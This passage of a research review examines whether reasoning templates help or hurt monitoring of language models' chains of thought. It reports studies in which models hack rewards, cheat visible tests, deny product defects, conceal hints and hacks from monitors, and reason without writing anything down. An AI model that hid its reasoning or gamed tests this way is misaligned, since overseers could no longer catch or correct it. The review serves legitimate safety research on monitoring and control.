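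Of the six instructions, the one to use JSON is the closest to a reasoning template, and no model ever followed it in its reasoning, though gpt-oss-120b used JSON in 75% of its answers. The language instruction was the easiest, and DeepSeek-R1 followed it every time. Some of the compliance was accidental, because the researchers set the word limit at a length that a fifth of each model's ordinary traces already fell under.

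Compliance also tended to be lower on harder problems, where reading the reasoning is most useful to a monitor. Kwon and colleagues did not test plain headings, which might be easier to follow than JSON.

Later tests on leading models gave similar results. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) describes instructions such as to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final output. OpenAI, which collaborated on the research, reports a range of 0.1% to 15.4% for reasoning across 13 models. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept doing so.

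A developer who asks for a template may therefore get it only in the visible answer, after the model has reasoned in its usual way. This is good for a monitor that can read both texts, because the free reasoning is intact and the templated answer adds a summary. A reviewer who sees only the answer may mistake it for the reasoning, though it was written afterwards. The answer may also not follow the template reliably. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that reasoning before answering can make a model worse at following instructions, apparently because it attends less to them.

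### Whether controllable models are harder to monitor

Low controllability makes templates harder to enforce, but many safety researchers welcome it because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning on request probably can't keep a plan out either. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) tested whether models with more control over their reasoning are harder to monitor.

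The researchers scored twelve models on eight instructions. Three called for adding text, such as numbering every sentence, and three for restyling it, such as writing in Spanish or in capitals. The other two were to leave out a given word and to avoid the first person. The researchers then correlated the models' rankings on each instruction with their rankings on six of Guan and colleagues' monitorability tests. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

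| Monitorability test | Adding or restyling text (six instructions) | Leaving out a word | Avoiding the first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the physics theorems a model used | 0.29 to 0.74 | −0.55 | −0.37 |
| Detecting a hint's influence on science answers | 0.01 to 0.43 | −0.35 | −0.13 |

The other four tests gave less clear results. On moral judgements, all eight instructions were associated with higher monitorability. Two other tests showed mostly weak relationships. On questions about a missing chart, results were mixed for adding and restyling and weakly negative for leaving things out.

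The two kinds of control seem to be separate skills. Models that were good at one adding or restyling task tended to be good at the others, with an average correlation of 0.61, and the two omission tasks correlated at 0.74. The average correlation between the two groups of tasks was −0.29.

A template is mostly a request to add and restyle text, so these results are mildly encouraging, but the evidence is weak. With only twelve models, a correlation weaker than about 0.59 is not statistically significant by the usual test, and none of the negative correlations in the table reaches that level. Most models scored near the maximum on the physics test, so small differences determined their rankings. The correlations also don't show that asking for a template makes a model easier to monitor, since some models may be better at both following formats and explaining themselves.

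Van Deventer and colleagues point out that most of the adding and restyling tasks require the model to depart from its usual style from the first word. A model that fails at this could still be able to add something misleading halfway through. Leaving out one word is much easier than concealing a line of thought. A strict template may require the model both to add or restyle text and to leave things out, because a form that allows only four fields excludes everything else.

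### Forcing the form with software

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In constrained generation, software tracks where the model is in the form. It sets the probability of any token that would break the form to zero and scales up the rest to total 100%, and the model chooses from those. If the fuel field accepts only a number, the model can't write anything else there. Every completed form is therefore valid, even if the model is poor at following instructions.

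But the software checks only the form. In the generator example, it accepts both 12 and 15 litres an hour, though only one is correct. The constraint can even replace an accurate entry with a false one. Suppose the data sheet didn't give the fuel rate, and without the constraint the model would write "not stated" 70% of the time, "12" 20% and "15" 10%. If the field accepts only numbers, the model writes "12" about 67% of the time and "15" about 33%, and never reports that the rate is missing. The New York hospital's compulsory employment field did allow a non-answer, because it accepted "N/A".

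Developers can avoid this problem by making "not stated" a valid entry. They can also have the software accept only quotations that appear word for word in the source document, though a genuine quotation may still not support the claim.

Researchers have disagreed about whether constraints make models less accurate. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) found that the models of the time reasoned less well when they had to use a set format, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. The company .txt repeated some of the tests with better prompts and found that structured output did at least as well as free text. The company has a commercial interest in this result because it sells constrained-generation software, but part of its criticism was sound. In some of the original tests, the model put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before it had reasoned.

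*CRANE* (2025) offered a compromise, in which the model reasons freely and the software constrains only the parts that need a fixed form, such as a formula. On symbolic maths and logic problems, this scored up to ten percentage points higher than the methods it was compared with, including fully constrained and fully free writing. The loss in accuracy therefore seems to depend heavily on which text the constraint covers. All these results come from models that are now old, and a developer would need to run the same tasks with and without the constraint to find out what a current model loses.

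Constraining the chain of thought itself is riskier than constraining the answer. Kwon and colleagues' models never reasoned in JSON, even when asked to, so software that forced them to would make them reason in a format they rarely produce.

### Rewarding the look of reasoning

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for filling in a "check" field convincingly. The model can earn the reward by checking its work and recording the result, or by skipping the check and writing a sentence that sounds like a result. Skipping the check is less work, and a grader who sees only the text can't tell the difference. Billing rules put similar pressure on clinicians to record examinations in the expected form.

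In the best-known study, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when a monitor found signs of misbehaviour in its reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* summarises the result as showing that such training can teach a model to keep misbehaving while making the misbehaviour harder to read. The obvious precaution is to grade only the output.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) shows that rewarding safe-looking outputs can make a model's reasoning look safe too, even when the reasoning itself is not graded. This can happen in two ways. The model may generalise the rewarded style from its answers to its reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning also makes an innocent-looking output more likely, because each part of the text influences what follows, so training reinforces that reasoning along with the output. A developer who rewards a neat template in the visible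 answer could therefore change the chain of thought as well. The paper proposes two countermeasures, which gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run that did put pressure on the reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. During training, signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so it still mentioned nearly two-thirds of them. In a comparable run without the pressure, the rate at which the model mentioned its hacks stayed about the same.

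Light pressure may do little harm. OpenAI discovered in 2026 that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, concludes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

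Researchers have proposed and tested a way to predict when training will damage the reasoning, by comparing the reward for the reasoning text with the reward for the result. If the text that scores well normally accompanies the behaviour that scores well, the rewards are aligned and training should be safe. If the rewards are unrelated, training should do little damage. They conflict when the best-scoring behaviour requires reasoning that the text reward penalises, because the model can then satisfy both only by hiding some of that reasoning.

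For templates, this suggests that rewarding a model for putting headings in a fixed order is fairly harmless, because the model can reason in any way and still use the headings. Rewarding it for writing "none" in a field for shortcuts is dangerous if it can also score well by taking them. A developer may not know whether it can, since people usually discover flaws in a scoring system only after a model has exploited them.

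The Frontier Model Forum notes that process supervision, in which people or models grade each step of the reasoning, might improve safety but may require training the chain of thought. It accepts that this could be the right choice even if monitorability suffers. A template would make process supervision easier to apply because it marks out the steps. Grading would also harm monitorability less if it mainly covered checkable fields, such as a line number or a recalculated figure, since a model can't get those right through tone alone.

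Ordinary training on answers can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines earlier reports that monitorability improves early in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It found that the effect depends on varied training data that includes practice in following instructions. Training that allowed longer responses could reduce the gain. The improvement coincided with narrower, more predictable reasoning, and often with answers that attended less to the reasoning and more to the prompt. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but this combination is a concern for anyone who wants reasoning to be both regular and necessary to the answer.

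### What a safety case would need from a template

A safety case is a step-by-step argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes one with two parts. The developer first shows that the model can't carry out a dangerous task, such as copying itself out of a secure server, without writing down its reasoning. They then show that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that makes the task possible.

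This argument doesn't require the reasoning to be faithful throughout. The model may include irrelevant text, or solve harmless problems without writing anything, as long as it can't think through the dangerous task unnoticed. Enforced structure could make such thinking harder to hide. If the model has to state what each step relies on and what it concludes, a monitor is more likely to notice a step with no good reason to be there, and the model has less room to hide a coded message.

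Structure could also weaken the first part. Schulz warns that blocking the section where a model normally reasons isn't enough to show what it can do without its chain of thought, because it can work through the problem in its visible response. The experiments with rows of dots showed that models can also gain computing time from meaningless filler. A template with ten compulsory fields gives the model room for both. A fair test would let the model fill those fields with any text and then check whether it could complete the dangerous task.

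Schulz also argues that a safety case for a widely deployed model must assume the model will encounter any prompt that explains how to evade the monitor. If such a prompt works in testing, the safety case fails. Reinforcement learning is harder to deal with, because enough of it can teach a model to evade a monitor completely. A developer would have to estimate how much pressure to evade the monitor was present in training. Training the model to produce tidy templates would raise that estimate, while asking for them in the prompt would not.

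### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

*Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a training method that rewards informative reasoning without enforcing a layout. The model answers the same prompt several times. For each attempt, the researchers calculate the probability of the output given its preceding reasoning, then compare this with the output's average probability given the reasoning from each of the attempts.

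> Reward = (1 / length of output) × [ log P(output | prompt, own reasoning) − log (average of P(output | prompt, reasoning) over all attempts) ]

Suppose the model answers the generator question four times, each time with a single word, and recommends B only once. B has a probability of 90% given the reasoning from that attempt and 10% given the reasoning from each of the others. The average is 30%, so that attempt's reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If all four attempts had contained the same stock sentence about weighing the requirements carefully, B would have been equally probable after each and the reward would have been zero, whereas any completeness score could still have given credit for the sentence.

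The method focuses on the least informative attempts, so the model gains little from improving reasoning that is already clear. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from inventing a private code. The training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

The researchers tested it on models whose reasoning had become less informative because of earlier training. One, based on Qwen2.5 7B, cheated on programming tasks by passing the visible tests without solving the problem. Another, based on gpt-oss-120b, acted as a customer-service agent and denied known product defects.

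| Model | Rate of misbehaviour | Share of misbehaviour the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 86.3% → 26.6% | 1.4% → 37.4% |
| Customer service | 55.6% → 24.5% | 39.5% → 93.1% |

For the programming model, the monitor's false-alarm rate stayed low, rising from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty, the monitor caught more of the cheating (54.5%) but raised false alarms on 20.1% of honest solutions. With the penalty, it still missed most of the remaining cheating. Much of the benefit came from the models behaving better rather than from bad behaviour becoming easier to see.

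In a third test, the researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b to reason briefly, which lowered its score for complete and readable reasoning on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The informativeness training then recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered only 24% of the loss on competition maths.

The method also helped a model that had not been deliberately damaged. On a set of harmful requests, one monitor's accuracy at predicting whether the response would be safe rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, where guessing would score 50%. But the training can pad the reasoning. On ethical questions, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning grew from about 33 sentences to 61, while passages that measurably changed the answer became less frequent.

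The main limitation is that reasoning can be informative about an output without being informative about what a monitor wants to know. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which introduced this reward, expresses the relationship as follows:

> I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

Here X is the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output, and Y some property of the output, such as whether it contains a cheat. The reward increases the left side. Monitoring depends on the first term on the right, but training could increase the second alone, which covers everything else about the output. The paper argues that monitorability can't get worse for any property if training only adds information to the reasoning. It concedes that nothing guarantees this, although in its experiments the two generally rose together.

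A model that copied a draft of its answer into its reasoning would score very well. In the generator case, "I'll recommend A" predicts the output almost perfectly but leaves out the manager's preference. Informativeness training could therefore be better at showing a monitor what a model is about to do than why. A template is better suited to showing why, since a developer can include a field for a particular influence if they know which one to ask about. Nobody appears to have combined the two by rewarding a model for template entries that predict its behaviour.

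### Confessions after the answer

In December 2025, OpenAI published a method it calls confessions. After answering, the model must write a report listing the instructions it was supposed to follow, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. This is effectively a reasoning template, but it covers the model's conduct and doesn't constrain the chain of thought.

A confession is rewarded differently from an ordinary template. A grader scores it only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. A "shortcuts taken" field in the answer itself would discourage such admissions, because they could lower the answer's score.

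OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. When the model misled the user or hid a failing in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. The confessions were therefore partly honest before training, which fits OpenAI's later finding that follow-up questions improve monitoring.

The method depends on the grader, because training may reward a convincing denial if the grader can't tell that it is false. A model also can't confess to something it doesn't know. In the Django case, a model that took `format` for the built-in function would have truthfully reported that it had followed every instruction. A confession also might not mention the manager's liking for generator A, because agreeing with the manager broke no instruction. Confessions are best suited to deliberate violations, which is also where a model has the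 most reason to write something innocent in a template it fills in during the task.

| Approach | What earns the reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a template | Fields that look right | The model can learn the appearance without the content |
| Informativeness training | Reasoning that predicts the output | It may reveal what the model will do but not why |
| Confessions | An honest report after the answer | The grader has to recognise a false report |

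### Rising controllability and unwritten reasoning

Two reports from late 2026 suggest that chains of thought are becoming less useful to monitors. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI's research on two indirect measures, controllability and how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. Some architectural changes, and better prediction of ordinary text before further training, improve unwritten reasoning. Both measures are imperfect, but the research concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

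The finding on text prediction matters because developers are always trying to make models predict text better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models which predict text better later do more without written reasoning. The post also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before writing a word. If that report is correct, the argument that long reasoning must pass through text applies less strongly to Astra. According to The Stack, OpenAI is nevertheless confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's fall in monitorability. The company says Astra's chains of thought are often shorter than before and more often empty or nearly empty.

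The UK AI Security Institute tested how well models solve maths problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

This limits what a completed template can show about the model's reasoning. The generator question takes a competent person a minute or two, so a model like Astra could have its answer before it wrote the first field. A reviewer could still use the entries to catch a wrong fuel rate, but would have little reason to think the model had needed them to reach its answer. A developer could measure which tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and treat a completed template as a possible record of that reasoning only for tasks that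 are much harder.

The trend in controllability is less clear. In March 2026, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* found that larger models had more control over their reasoning and that further reinforcement learning reduced it. OpenAI's November research found that reinforcement learning can increase control, though the two studies may have covered different models and kinds of training. Control has not risen steadily from one model to the next. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody noticed when it came out because the test didn't exist yet.

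Where controllability rises, templates become easier to enforce. If a model follows format instructions in its chain of thought, the developer can enforce a template with a prompt alone and avoid training that might damage the reasoning. But the completed template becomes weaker evidence of how the model reasoned. Liu and colleagues' models could already fill in every field while hiding a hint they had been told not to mention, and the UK institute found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning. The institute's tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this unprompted.

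The same tests found that models still struggled to keep something out of reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. A short form gives a model far fewer chances to accidentally reveal what it is hiding. A developer who replaces a long chain of thought with a page of fields would remove something that currently makes concealment difficult.
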